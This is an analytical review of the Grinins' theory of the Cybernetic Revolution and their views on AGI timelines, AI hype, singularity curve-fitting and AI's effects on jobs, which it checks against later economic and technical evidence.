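# Anton Grinin's views on artificial intelligence, AGI and AI risk

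## The Grinins and their theory of the Cybernetic Revolution

Anton Grinin is a Russian biologist by training who writes about technology, long-run history and the future, almost always with Leonid Grinin, a philosopher of history and sociologist. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the tasks a human can, is still far off and may never come. They expect AI to remain a tool, and they think the danger comes from the states, corporations and elites that control it. Much of this follows from a theory of technological history that they developed well before the present AI boom. According to that theory, humanity is going through its third great change in how it produces things, the Cybernetic Revolution, which runs from the 1950s to about the 2070s and includes AI as one of several components.

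### Authors and texts

Anton Grinin holds the Russian degree of Candidate of Biological Sciences, roughly a PhD, and is a research fellow at Lomonosov Moscow State University. He also works at two smaller institutions, including the Volgograd Centre for Social Research, which Leonid Grinin directs. His main interests are evolution and Big History (the study of the past as a single story from the origin of the universe onwards), according to *Contributors to the issue* on Social Studies, the website that carries the Grinins' journals. Leonid has far more publications, over 470 according to Social Studies' *Grinin, Leonid*. Anton and Leonid wrote their main text on AI with Igor Grinin of Volgograd State Technical University.

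The Grinins developed their theory before they made AI their main subject. Grinin and Grinin (2015) set it out in the article *The Cybernetic Revolution and Historical Process*, then in a 216-page book, *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems* (2016). They updated the forecast in a Russian article, *Будущие технологии XXI столетия* ("Future Technologies of the 21st Century", 2022), and in an English chapter, *Technologies: Limitless Possibilities and Effective Control* (2023), part of a report to the Russian Association of the Club of Rome. AI is the main subject only in the two-part article by all three Grinins, published in Russian in 2023 and in English in 2024. The March part, *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (Grinin, Grinin and Grinin, 2024), covers the history of computing, definitions and some forecasts. The subtitle of the September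 part poses the question of whether AI is "Terra Incognita or Controlled Force". Also in 2024, Springer published *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging*, which Leonid and Anton Grinin wrote with the social scientist Andrey Korotayev.

The English version of the AI article appeared in *Social Evolution & History*, whose editor-in-chief is Leonid Grinin. He is also the founder and director of the journal's publisher, Uchitel, according to *Short Author Biographies* (2024). Uchitel also published the 2016 book. These connections don't make the arguments wrong, but readers cannot assume that they received the outside scrutiny an unconnected journal would have given them. The 2023 chapter and the 2024 book were published by Springer, which is an outside publisher.

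The views in these texts should not be credited to Anton Grinin alone. The texts use "we" without marking who contributed what, and the core of the theory goes back to works that Leonid Grinin published alone in 2006 and 2007. No statement on AI under Anton Grinin's name alone has come to light, nor has any text on AI by the Grinins from 2025 or 2026. Their joint article of November 2025 deals with modernization and destabilization in Africa. Korotayev's views also need separate treatment, because a 2025 paper he wrote with Akaev and Ilyin is far from the Grinins' position. *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* examines the likelihood of human-level AI as early as 2027–2029, and its title places the world on the threshold of a "technological singularity", loosely the point at which machines outpace human understanding.

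### Production revolutions and their phases

The theory starts from the claim that technological change is the most fundamental reason why societies move from one stage of history to the next. Grinin and Grinin divide history into four "production principles", or basic ways of producing what people need: hunter-gatherer, craft-agrarian, trade-industrial and scientific-cybernetic. Three production revolutions mark the borders between them. Each revolution has an initial phase, in which a new sector emerges and exists for a long time alongside the old technologies; a modernization phase, in which people improve and spread what they have already invented; and a final phase, in which a new wave of innovation brings the new way of producing to full strength. The 2015 article gives these dates:

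| Revolution | Initial phase | Modernization phase | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrarian | 12,000–9,000 years ago: hoe farming and herding | 9,000–5,500 years ago: new crops, animals and tools | 5,500–3,500 years ago: irrigation and ploughing |
| Industrial | 15th–16th centuries: shipping, watermills, division of labour | 17th–early 18th centuries: a complex industrial sector | 1730–1830s: machines and steam |
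| Cybernetic | 1950s–1990s: automation, electronics, synthetic materials | 1990s–2030s: spread of computers, internet and mobile phones | 2030s–2070s: self-regulating systems |

To make a forecast from this table, the Grinins assume that each phase plays the same role in every revolution and that the ratio between the phases' lengths stays roughly constant. They can then use the two finished revolutions to estimate when the phases of the third will occur.

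Their own dates allow a rough check. In the Agrarian Revolution, the modernization phase lasted about 1.17 times as long as the initial phase (3,500 years against 3,000). *The Cybernetic Revolution*, Harper's (2026) review essay on the 2024 book, reports more exact dates for the Industrial Revolution, with an initial phase from 1430 to 1600 and modernization from 1600 to 1730, a ratio of about 0.76. If the initial phase of the Cybernetic Revolution lasted about 42 years, from 1950 to the early 1990s, these ratios imply a modernization phase of 32 to 49 years, and the final phase could begin at any time from the mid-2020s to the early 2040s. The 2030s fall inside that range, but it is wide and rests on two cases.

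The 2022 article also changes the dates. It ends the initial phase in the 1970s and starts modernization in the 1980s, although another passage keeps the older span of 1950–1990s for the initial phase. If the initial phase lasted only thirty years, the same ratios would put the end of modernization between 2003 and 2015. The starting date of the 2030s is therefore based at least as much on judgement about the present as on any regularity in the past.

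In the Grinins' theory, new technologies spread quickly in the first half of a modernization phase. In the second half, the market saturates, growth slows and inventors look for something new, but a decisive component is still missing. Deep political change also belongs to this phase, as with the English, American and French revolutions of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In 2022 the Grinins saw such a slowdown in machine-building, transport, energy and most services, and took it as support for their theory. The AI boom has since made that interpretation harder to defend.

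### Self-regulating systems

On this view, people will use self-regulating systems for production in the final phase. Grinin and Grinin define a self-regulating system as one that regulates itself by responding to feedback from its environment "in a pre-programmed and intelligent way", with little or no human intervention. One of their examples is the medical ventilator, which controls several parameters, chooses the most suitable operating mode and detects critical situations, so nobody has to adjust it for each breath. Other examples are artificial hearts, navigation systems that plot a driver's route and programs that buy and sell shares thousands of times a day.

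Factories had automatic devices long before 1950, but the Grinins argue that these only supplemented an economy that still ran on machines and the senses, strength and skill of their operators. In the Cybernetic Revolution, automatic control becomes central. So far most self-regulating systems are technical or informational. The Grinins expect the final phase to bring many more in biology, medicine, farming and the environment, as well as "socio-technical" systems that regulate dealings between authorities and citizens. They expect these systems to save energy and materials on a large scale. They see that saving as the underlying meaning of the revolution, because without it living standards could not rise for a world population that will grow until at least the 2070s.

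The later texts define such systems more strictly. By 2022 the systems must make complex decisions on their own as well as run without people, and the Grinins by then often call them self-managing. The category is still very broad. It includes satellites, ventilators and trading programs, which have little in common except that few people attend to them. The 2022 article adds that technological breakthroughs will lead to self-managing systems in whatever field they begin. It is hard to imagine what could refute that forecast. The forecast about medicine would be much easier to refute, so it is a more useful test of the theory.

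### Why medicine, and why the 2030s

The Grinins' choice of medicine is guided by two patterns from the earlier revolutions. First, the sector that dominates the middle of a revolution tends not to lead at its end, as when cotton replaced wool, the most important branch of early industry. By analogy, information and communication technology, the symbol of the current phase, should give way to another sector. In 2015 the Grinins expected the technology's next great advance around the 2050s, with machines taking over most programming, a change that has begun decades early. Second, the decisive innovation comes from a field that already exists but is not yet central to the economy, as with irrigation in early farming societies and cotton in the first half of the eighteenth century.

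Grinin and Grinin use these cases to list the conditions a breakthrough sector must meet. It must supply a basic necessity, address its society's main problems, draw many other fields together and meet little resistance to new methods. It also needs high profits, steady demand and plenty of room for productivity to grow. They reject green energy because they expect it won't fully replace older sources. They reject robotics because of the volume of investment, the unsolved technical problems and the level of interest at the time. They conclude that only medicine meets every condition. People are always ready to pay for health, and society puts fewer obstacles in the way of new treatments than of other new technologies. The world's middle class is also growing. Ageing populations need more care and leave fewer workers to provide it, so anything that lets older people work longer has great economic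 value.

The breakthrough would be a rapid growth in the ability to correct or even modify human biology, through cultivated tissues and organs, surgery with far less cutting, and perhaps some changes to the genome. A successful way of fighting cancer might trigger it, since cancer calls for solutions at the genetic level. The Grinins draw this idea from the history of cotton, where the attempt to close a narrow gap between the speeds of spinning and weaving led to many other inventions. They expect it to take two or three decades to get from the first steps in the 2030s and 2040s to mass-market services.

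The Grinins expect a cluster of technologies to merge around medicine, which they call MANBRIC: medicine, additive technologies (3D printing), nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and cognitive technology. The 2015 article used the acronym MBNRIC, and the 2016 book added the A for "additive". Hospitals already combine several of these fields, with printers that help to make artificial tissue, nanotechnology in vaccines and robots in the operating theatre. The 2024 book adds patent counts. According to Harper, they show that patents in the MANBRIC fields kept rising after 1985, while patents in technologies that were prominent in 1985 fell until 2005, recovered for about a decade and then fell again. This is decent evidence that the seven fields are growing, but not much evidence on whether they will merge, or whether medicine will be at the centre if they do.

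The weakest step in the argument is probably ruling out every field except medicine. Investment and public interest can change completely in ten years, and in AI they have. By 2024 Grinin and colleagues were themselves writing about the enormous sums going into it. The conditions that left medicine as the only candidate in 2015 might not do so today.

### AI as an engine

In the theory, AI is important but subordinate. Grinin and colleagues define it as a "specific universal technology" that is part of almost every self-managing system, as an electric motor is part of an electric car or an internal combustion engine is part of a tractor. Thousands of different machines contain engines, but the engine does not determine how all of them work. Similarly, they argue, AI determines the functions of many self-managing systems but by no means all, since some are medical, physiological, biotechnological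 or genetic. They picture AI as a block that engineers will fit into a system, in a simple or complex version depending on the task, much as one adds memory to a computer or upgrades its graphics card.

If AI is an engine, then even spectacular progress in AI is progress in one component, and the Grinins state in their 2022 article that information technologies cannot bring about the coming breakthrough by themselves, only as part of other technologies. The analogy also prepares for their claim that AI will stay a tool in human hands. But it fits less well with other parts of the article, where they credit AI with goals, planning and learning, and list areas in which people already leave final decisions to algorithms, including trading on financial markets, granting loans and recognizing the contents of luggage at borders. An engine supplies power but does not steer, while in these cases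 the algorithms determine what the whole system does.

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI models trained on vast amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend and what benefits them. Much of the wider debate on AI risk concerns alignment, but the Grinins worry chiefly that states, intelligence services and large corporations may monopolise the technology.

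### Two reviews of the 2024 book

Both reviews discussed here appeared in *Social Evolution & History*, which Leonid Grinin edits, so their objections deserve more weight than their praise.

Komlosy (2025), *What Could Happen in the Next One Hundred Years?*, is a sympathetic reading by Andrea Komlosy of the University of Vienna, who had already used the Grinins' framework in her own work on the COVID-19 lockdowns. She accepts the sequence of three revolutions and praises the book for linking technology to the ageing of the world's population. She doubts that there is a more precise forecast of the passage from industrial to "cybernetic capitalism". The book treats the revolution's completion as certain, but she is not convinced that it must proceed as predicted. She also finds a streak of "technological solutionism", the belief that clever devices make life better, and too little attention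 to the limits of such systems and to the people who will refuse them. She notes that the book never uses the word "capitalism", though it appears to assume that the capitalist world-system will continue. She adds that the prolonged, protected and monitored life it envisions may endanger the freedoms that the authors want to defend.

Komlosy's main example of resistance is the pandemic, which in her view sped up digital control and provoked a mass movement against it. She wrongly describes COVID-19 as a fairly curable disease that governments and media turned into a crisis, a claim contradicted by the millions of deaths. Her objection does not depend on that claim, however. The theory works with phases lasting decades or centuries and does not obviously account for public refusal, which could change the pace or direction of the Cybernetic Revolution.

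Antony Harper, of Benedictine University in Illinois, mostly summarizes the book chapter by chapter and accepts its periods, its conditions for a breakthrough sector and its choice of medicine. Harper finds the prospect of systems that make decisions beyond human control "both intriguing and frightening". Most of Harper's reservations come at the end, where Harper argues that a cybernetic society would need designers who deliberately build variety into its systems, because selection that keeps narrowing the options leads to a dead end, and a society with slim margins of error is vulnerable to shocks from inside and outside. Harper also remarks that one can assess the revolution's direction only after the fact. Harper does not press this point, but it is damaging to a forecast that covers a hundred years. Neither reviewer works through the arithmetic behind the phase dates.

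## Artificial general intelligence and the pace of AI progress

### What counts as AGI

In the first part of their 2024 article, Grinin and colleagues give two definitions of AGI. The first describes a hypothetical agent that can understand or learn any intellectual task that humans or animals can. The second, which they consider more precise, only requires a system to perform most of the tasks humans can. In a footnote to the second part, they use a much stricter definition, AI that can perform any task humans can. They don't explain which tasks count or how to measure success.

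The Grinins also comment on a list of abilities required for AGI from a 2023 article by the website Business World. The list includes abstract reasoning, foresight, practical wisdom, a grasp of cause and effect, and transfer learning (using what was learned from one problem to solve a related one). It also includes navigation, perception of colour and depth, reading and extending computer code, an intuitive understanding of language in context, decisions that take account of people's values, and motor skills such as taking keys out of a pocket. The Grinins remark that it is hard enough to find a person with abstract reasoning, foresight and practical wisdom, and that it will be harder still to give these to a machine. They regard navigation as more or less achieved. They conclude from the example of taking out keys that AGI must be a physical machine as well as a program.

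This list is much harder to meet than the definition they prefer. If few people have practical wisdom, a machine without it could still do most of what people do. Requiring motor skills rules out any system that exists only as software, however good it is at intellectual work. But in the same article the Grinins credit existing AI with planning, understanding texts and generalizing from information, so by their own account AI already had some of the listed abilities in 2024.

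The term "super mind" appears in the title but not in the body of either part. The title links it to AGI, but they define AGI as roughly matching a human, not surpassing one. A mind far beyond ours comes up mainly when they quote the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who fears that AI will become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. They call this "technological hysteria" and then discuss the people who control the technology.

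### Why the Grinins think it is far off

The Grinins describe AGI as hypothetical and say it may be impossible even in principle. They call it "still far away" but give no date. They also write that systems such as ChatGPT have brought it much closer than many specialists expected, and that progress may speed up considerably. These statements are compatible with each other, but also with almost any outcome.

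They attribute the recent leap mainly to spending by governments and companies on supercomputers and large teams of specialists, which led to rapid improvement in LLMs. Spending did contribute, but the high cost of the models' abilities doesn't make them less real. Better algorithms also contributed by letting developers get more out of the same computing power.

As a second reason, Grinin and colleagues write that the most advanced neural networks have dozens of layers, while the human brain has hundreds of thousands or even millions. A layer in an artificial network is a stage of processing that passes its results to the next. "Dozens" is fair for LLMs of that period, since GPT-3, which they discuss, has 96 layers. But the figure for the brain is wrong. Anatomists count six layers in most of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. The figure is also too high if a layer means a stage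 of processing. People can recognize an object in roughly 150 milliseconds, and a neuron needs several milliseconds to pass a signal on, which leaves time for a few dozen steps in a row.

A more charitable reading is that signals in the brain travel in loops, so a long train of thought takes many steps. But an LLM also runs through all its layers again for each piece of a word it writes. With 96 layers, an answer of 2,000 pieces takes 192,000 steps.

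The brain's complexity is a better argument that AGI is far off. The Grinins describe an American project to map one cubic millimetre of brain tissue, in which researchers cut about 25,000 slices, took 125 million photographs and traced a billion connections between cells. The Grinins consider knowledge of the brain one of the main drivers of AI, and see gaps in that knowledge as an obstacle. If AGI required a map like this of the whole brain, it would be a very long way off, but LLMs have advanced without one.

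Whether LLMs can lead to AGI depends partly on what they are. Grinin and colleagues repeat three possibilities from the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski: an LLM could be a parrot that understands nothing, a rival to the human mind, or an alien intelligence that solves problems without having a picture of the world. They decline to analyse Sejnowski's own answer and don't choose between the three. Their only experimental evidence that AI lacks understanding comes from Harvard psychologists' tests of DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, and has little bearing on the systems of 2026.

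### Share prices and hype

The Grinins suspect that much, and perhaps most, of the excitement since 2023 comes from attempts to push up share prices. Their best example is Tesla. On 12 September 2023 analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley linked the carmaker to AI because of its planned supercomputer, Dojo, which they thought could add $600 billion to the company's value. Tesla's shares rose by more than 10% that day, adding $80 billion to its value. The Grinins also cite the data firm FactSet, which calculated that companies that mentioned AI in their second-quarter reports did better on the stock market than those that did not. They compare this with the dot-com bubble of the 1990s.

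These examples are good evidence that investors were paying for the mere mention of AI. They are weak evidence of how capable AI was or would become, because a promoter's self-serving claims can still be true. The dot-com comparison can also support either side, since many internet companies failed in 2001 but, as the Grinins themselves note, the internet kept spreading at unprecedented speed.

In a footnote, the Grinins also predicted that companies were unlikely to be able to sell the new chatbots to a wide range of buyers, and pointed out that some of the services were free. By 2025, however, millions of people were paying for ChatGPT subscriptions.

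### Forecasts against the record

Grinin and colleagues thought it quite possible that in 10, 15 or 20 years LLM applications would advance "to a degree that we cannot imagine today". They expected LLM assistants to become ubiquitous in a decade or two and to outperform Siri and Alexa many times over. The first forecast is too vague to test strictly, but on any ordinary reading progress has been far faster. In July 2025, ten months after they published it, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal.

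The Grinins also rejected IBM's claim that the rate of change in AI would increase tenfold, though they expected a significant increase. They don't explain how to measure that rate, so it is hard to tell who was right.

The economic forecast has held up better. Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. The Grinins replied that even 1% would be optimistic. Over a decade, a 7% gain would add about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year, while a 1% gain would add about 0.1 points, too little to detect in world statistics. Neither figure can be checked yet because the decade has years left to run.

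"Baumol's cost disease", which Kapeliushnikov (2025) discusses in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of singularity in economics*, is a theoretical reason to expect a modest effect. Sectors in which productivity grows fastest tend to shrink as a share of GDP, so the slow sectors increasingly determine overall growth. This supports the Grinins' suspicion that 7% is too high, but it does not show that the limit is 1%.

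Grinin and colleagues were less accurate about Stargate, a $100 billion supercomputing project that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing in 2024. They had "serious doubts" that anyone would build it and thought the announcement was more likely to serve the stock market rally. In January 2025, OpenAI set out a larger plan under the same name in *Announcing The Stargate Project*. OpenAI and its partners, including the investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle, intended to spend $500 billion over four years. By September 2025, part of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running, and the partners had plans for nearly seven gigawatts of capacity. The Grinins can still claim that the original scheme, a single cluster paid for by Microsoft, did not go ahead in that form, and that not all of the planned capacity has been built. But companies are now building on a scale that the Grinins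 doubted they would.

### An AI boom before the medical breakthrough

The Grinins expected information technology to lose its leading role and medicine to start the next great wave of innovation in the 2030s. In 2024 they argued that the AI boom fitted this forecast. Most people already had a phone and an internet connection, so the old markets were growing slowly and the large digital companies turned to generative AI. The "internet of things" had disappointed and self-driving cars had stalled. The Grinins saw this as typical of the end of a modernization phase, when new technologies no longer look so groundbreaking.

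This view has some merit, since neural networks are an old invention, which the Grinins themselves trace to Frank Rosenblatt's work of 1957, and one can describe LLMs as a very successful improvement of them. But it is hard to argue in 2026 that the new technologies don't look groundbreaking. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) also wrote that technological progress had slowed since the 1990s and would not speed up until the mid-2030s or early 2040s. If AI is already speeding up technological progress, the acceleration has come about ten years earlier than the theory predicted, and in a different sector.

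The AI boom therefore counts against the timetable and the choice of medicine as the leader. It counts less against the broader idea of an age of self-regulating systems, since AI agents that carry out long tasks alone closely match what the Grinins predicted. They could also reply that AI is helping medicine develop, and that medicine would still lead from the 2030s. That reply is legitimate as long as they accept that this part of the theory is wrong if medicine is still following AI in the 2040s.

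### The singularity calculation

The 2022 study expands a paper that the same three researchers published in 2020, and it contains the Grinins' most mathematical forecast. Grinin and colleagues divide the last 40,000 years into four production principles, each with six phases. The first three phases of each principle make up a production revolution, and the other three cover the spread and maturity of its technologies. The researchers measure the rate of technological change by the frequency of transitions between phases, which is one divided by the length of a phase in years. For example, the phase from 1730 to 1830 lasted 100 years, so its rate is 0.01 transitions a year. The earliest phase lasted 10,000 years, so its rate is 0.0001.

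To these rates they fit a hyperbola:

V = C / (T − t)

In the equation V = C / (T − t), V is the rate of change in year t, C is a constant, and T is the "singularity", the year in which the denominator reaches zero and the rate becomes infinite. The best fit to the 19 completed phases gives C = 1.55 and T = 2018. Adding the four phases that the theory forecasts for 1995 to 2080, with lengths of 35, 25, 15 and 10 years, gives C = 3.32 and T = 2106.

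For 1774, this equation gives 3.32 / 332 = 0.01 transitions a year, or one a century, which matches the phase from 1730 to 1830. For 2026, it gives 3.32 / 80 = 0.0415, or one transition every 24 years. For 2096, it gives one every three years, and in 2106 the equation is undefined because the denominator reaches zero.

The three researchers interpret 2106 as the date before which progress must depart from the curve. They don't expect infinite progress that year, or a takeover by machines. Progress would speed up from the 2030s, then begin to slow towards the end of the century and stay slower. The equation has no separate term for AI, and they attribute both changes mainly to the ageing of the world's population. At first, older societies need new medicine and labour-saving machines and have large pension funds to invest. Later, as population growth ends, a more conservative and less acquisitive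 population wants fewer new things, and the economy moves away from endless growth in consumption.

The calculation is weak because four forecast points out of 23 move its date for the singularity by 88 years, and those points come from the theory that the calculation is meant to extend. Both curves account for about 98% of the variation, so the fit can't help to choose between the two dates. The researchers also set the borders between the phases themselves and acknowledge rounding the earlier dates for the calculation.

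### Human-level AI by 2029?

Other researchers have fitted the same kind of curve to different data. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis* compares two lists of turning points in the history of life and humanity. Theodore Modis compiled one, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used in his book on the singularity, and the physicist Alexander Panov compiled the other. Korotayev adds a world population curve that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960.

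| Data behind the curve | Date at which the curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 19 completed phases of technology (Grinin and colleagues) | 2018 |
| The same, with four forecast phases | 2106 |
| 27 milestones since the origin of the Milky Way (Modis) | 2029 |
| 20 turning points since the origin of life (Panov) | 2027 |
| World population from the year 1 to 1958 (von Foerster) | 13 November 2026 |

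The agreement between Modis and Panov is the most impressive result here, because they worked independently and had no source in common. But it may reflect a habit they share with most historians of dividing the recent past more finely than the remote past. The population curve is a reason for caution, because it fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates extremely well, yet population growth departed from it in the early 1970s and the date derived from it has now passed without incident.

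Korotayev saw no reason in these curves to expect an enormous acceleration around 2027–2029. He thought the dates more likely to mark an inflection point, after which the pace of change would gradually fall. But in a 2025 article, he, Akaev and Ilyin put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one, on the grounds that these years coincide with the singularity of the evolutionary curves. They expect a turning point lasting 15 to 20 years, in which a "symbiosis" of humans and AI becomes the leading force of development. The Grinins, who worked with Korotayev on the 2106 calculation, were still calling AGI a hypothesis in 2024.

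Matching dates cannot justify a probability close to one. Kurzweil also forecasts 2029, and one of the curves uses milestones from his own book, so the agreement is less surprising than it looks. More importantly, the curves measure how often major changes happen, not how intelligent machines are. According to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), if the singularity means the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, the growth leading up to it could be linear or even slower. AI could therefore reach that level without hyperbolic growth, which could itself end in a slowdown before producing AGI.

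Economic data are a better test of whether explosive growth is coming. Kapeliushnikov argues that if a singularity were near, its first signs would already be visible as unusual movements in the main macroeconomic indicators. He concludes that explosive growth is not coming soon, if it comes at all. For AGI, the best evidence is what AI systems can do, and their abilities now make human-level performance on most intellectual tasks by 2029 look much more likely than the Grinins' "still far away" suggests. The machine the Grinins demand, with practical wisdom and the dexterity to take keys out of a pocket, could take considerably longer.

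## Jobs, inequality and dependence on AI

The Grinins think AI can change working life without matching a human being. They expect it to start as an assistant and then, over decades, to take over more of what office workers, artists and drivers do. They dismiss the best-known forecasts of sudden mass job losses. They also worry that people who rely on AI will stop thinking for themselves.

### Why they reject the 2030 forecasts

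Grinin and colleagues cite reports by McKinsey, PricewaterhouseCoopers and a firm they call Nelson predicting that AI will replace 30–50% of today's jobs by 2030. They call such figures "horror stories" and insist that nothing on that scale can happen. One reason is that they suspect hype, as they do with the AI boom in general. The other is that people have predicted for about 15 years that robots would soon replace humans everywhere, yet employers cannot find enough workers.

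They are right to reject the figures, but a better reason is that the share of working hours AI could automate isn't the share of jobs that would be lost. McKinsey estimated in 2023 that technology could automate activities that take up to 30% of US working hours by 2030. If AI does 30% of the work of ten accountants, their employer could keep all ten and take on more clients, or dismiss three. The outcome depends largely on how much more accounting people buy once it gets cheaper, which can't be determined by measuring AI's abilities.

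The labour shortage is weaker evidence, because much of it comes from ageing, and a country can be short of nurses while its copywriters lose work. In their 2022 article, Grinin and Grinin expected robots to ease this shortage by replacing people in catering, hotels and cleaning, and thought that nannies and carers might become the most common type of robot. Automation of that kind fills vacancies, whereas an LLM that writes advertisements mostly competes with people who already have jobs.

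### An assistant first

In the first stage, the Grinins expect AI to help workers rather than compete with them, just as satellite navigation made taxi drivers' work easier without replacing them. They give the example of the researcher Patrick Mineault, who used LLMs to search 40,000 papers on neuroscience and AI for those that connect the two fields. They think a whole department could not have done this by hand. (He found 1,500 such papers according to the Russian version of 2023, and 15,000 according to the English one.) They also compare LLMs to Excel, which lets people who aren't mathematicians build mathematical models. In their theory, this is part of a long reversal of centuries of increasing specialization, with people coming to have broad skills, supported by self-regulating systems.

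The comparison with taxi drivers is less reassuring than it sounds, because an assistant can make a skill less valuable without replacing anyone who has it. Satellite navigation and ride-hailing apps allowed people who didn't know a city's streets to compete with drivers who had spent years learning them. Grinin and colleagues warn that if AI makes programming much easier, demand for more programmers may fall, and so may most programmers' incomes.

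For a few occupations they say how long replacement will take:

| Occupation | The Grinins' forecast |
|---|---|
| Translators | Already under threat |
| Writers of journalism, advertising, medical and scientific texts | AI begins to replace them actively within 5–15 years |
| Taxi drivers and other drivers | Within 30 years |
| Programmers | A process lasting decades |
| Teachers and lecturers | At least several decades, and probably never completely |

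The forecast for writers was made in 2023, so it refers to 2028–2038. The Grinins give no dates for most of the other occupations on their list, which includes proofreaders, bank staff, illustrators, cooks and waiters, and "to some extent" lawyers, doctors and accountants.

Their forecast for drivers already looks cautious. In the 2024 book on ageing, Grinin et al. wrote that self-driving cars were still being tested and that a driver had to remain in the seat, ready to take over. This was out of date when the book appeared, because Waymo, a sister company of Google, had been offering the public driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020. By 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of them a week in several American cities. Most drivers still have their jobs, but the technical obstacle the Grinins described is gone where Waymo operates.

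### What has happened to programmers and translators

The Grinins predict that AI will first displace the less skilled members of each creative profession, and of programming, because the best will be very hard to replace. US payroll data fit this prediction well. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records covering millions of workers, found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22–25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers held steady or grew. Age is only a rough guide to skill, but beginners do more of the simple coding that AI handles easily.

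AI may not explain the whole fall, because technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The three economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, and they still found a decline for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI therefore probably caused at least part of the fall. If so, the Grinins were right about the order, but an effect they expected to unfold over decades was visible in less than three years.

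Their caution has held up better across the wider labour market. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers and journalists, to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either and could rule out average changes of more than about 1%. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of the AI company Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among American workers in the most exposed occupations, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations.

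These results are compatible if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners before they dismiss anyone. They also predate the AI agents of late 2026, which can do much longer tasks alone, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect will become.

Translators show a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American regions by their use of Google Translate between 2010 and 2023. They found that translator jobs grew more slowly where people used it more, and estimated that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, which translates much better. The Grinins were therefore right that translators were under threat, and the threat had been growing for years.

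### Creative destruction and its condition

Grinin and colleagues don't expect these losses to cause permanent mass unemployment. They cite "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for new industries growing by displacing old ones, and expect many new occupations to appear. The computer company Dell predicted that 85% of the jobs that will matter in 15 years don't exist yet. The Grinins think this figure is meant to shock people but contains some truth. They also point to photography, which now has far fewer professionals and studios, though good photographers still find work.

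They attach the condition that the destruction must not be too severe, painful or rapid, which is why they want regulation now. Cotton, one of the main examples in their theory of history, shows why this condition matters. Mechanical spinning at first brought plenty of work to Britain's handloom weavers. Then power looms spread, the weavers' earnings collapsed, and by 1850 most had left the trade. The textile industry grew throughout, but its growth did little to help middle-aged weavers.

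The Grinins don't say how fast is too fast. The most specific restriction they discuss is a copyright rule against training AI on other people's works. They think such a ban would generally be justified and suggest that Japan may be moving towards one, but Japanese law has permitted most such training since 2019. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. A ban would probably help writers and illustrators more than programmers, many of whom have published their code under licences that let anyone reuse it.

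For Schumpeter's process to create work for people, they must also be better than machines at the new jobs. They were better than earlier machines, each of which could do only a few things. AGI could learn many of the new occupations too, so the Grinins' confidence that people will have new jobs depends on their doubtful belief that AGI is far off.

The same problem affects the Grinins' advice to workers. They recommend improving skills and finding niches, because they expect that nobody will see any point in developing AI for narrow areas. This made sense when developers built a separate system for every task, but a general model can be useful in niches its developers never thought about. The advice also fits badly with the Grinins' expectation that narrow specialization is disappearing.

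### Who gains and who loses

The most familiar gap is between people who have mastered AI and people who haven't. IBM argued in 2023 that humans who use AI will replace humans who don't, and Grinin and colleagues call this a very interesting idea, since it treats AI as a tool. But if one employee with AI does the work of five, four people have lost their jobs, and it makes little difference to them whether AI or a colleague using it replaced them.

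The Grinins doubt that the winners will be "inforgs", which they define as people who spend more time in digital reality than asleep. (The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who popularized the term, used it for all humans, as organisms that live on information.) The Grinins' definition covers anyone who spends eight hours at an office computer and an evening on the phone, a much larger group than the enthusiasts they have in mind. They think people who combine command of the technology with analytical skill and independent judgement will do best. That seems right, partly because skill with a particular tool doesn't last. AI has become easier to use with each generation, so knowing how to operate it is a smaller advantage than knowing when it is wrong.

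AI can narrow the gap in performance between beginners and experts in a profession, but it can also give employers a reason to hire fewer beginners. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced and almost none among the best. The Grinins anticipated this narrowing when they wrote that AI would let many non-professionals enter skilled fields. If employers hire fewer beginners, it is unclear where the next generation of experts will come from, because most experts learned by doing simple work first. The Grinins don't discuss this problem, though it is especially awkward for their theory, in which an ageing society is short of young workers.

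The gap between AI's owners and everyone else could be the widest. Grinin and colleagues discuss it using IBM's phrase "augmented work", meaning a partnership of humans and machines. IBM expected 40% of workers, or 1.4 billion of the world's 3.4 billion, to need new skills within three years. The Grinins thought this would take far longer, and the three years have passed without retraining on anything like that scale. They misread some of IBM's other figures, reporting that 97% of jobs in procurement and 73% in marketing would become augmented work. These were the percentages of executives who thought AI was more likely to assist employees in those departments than to replace them.

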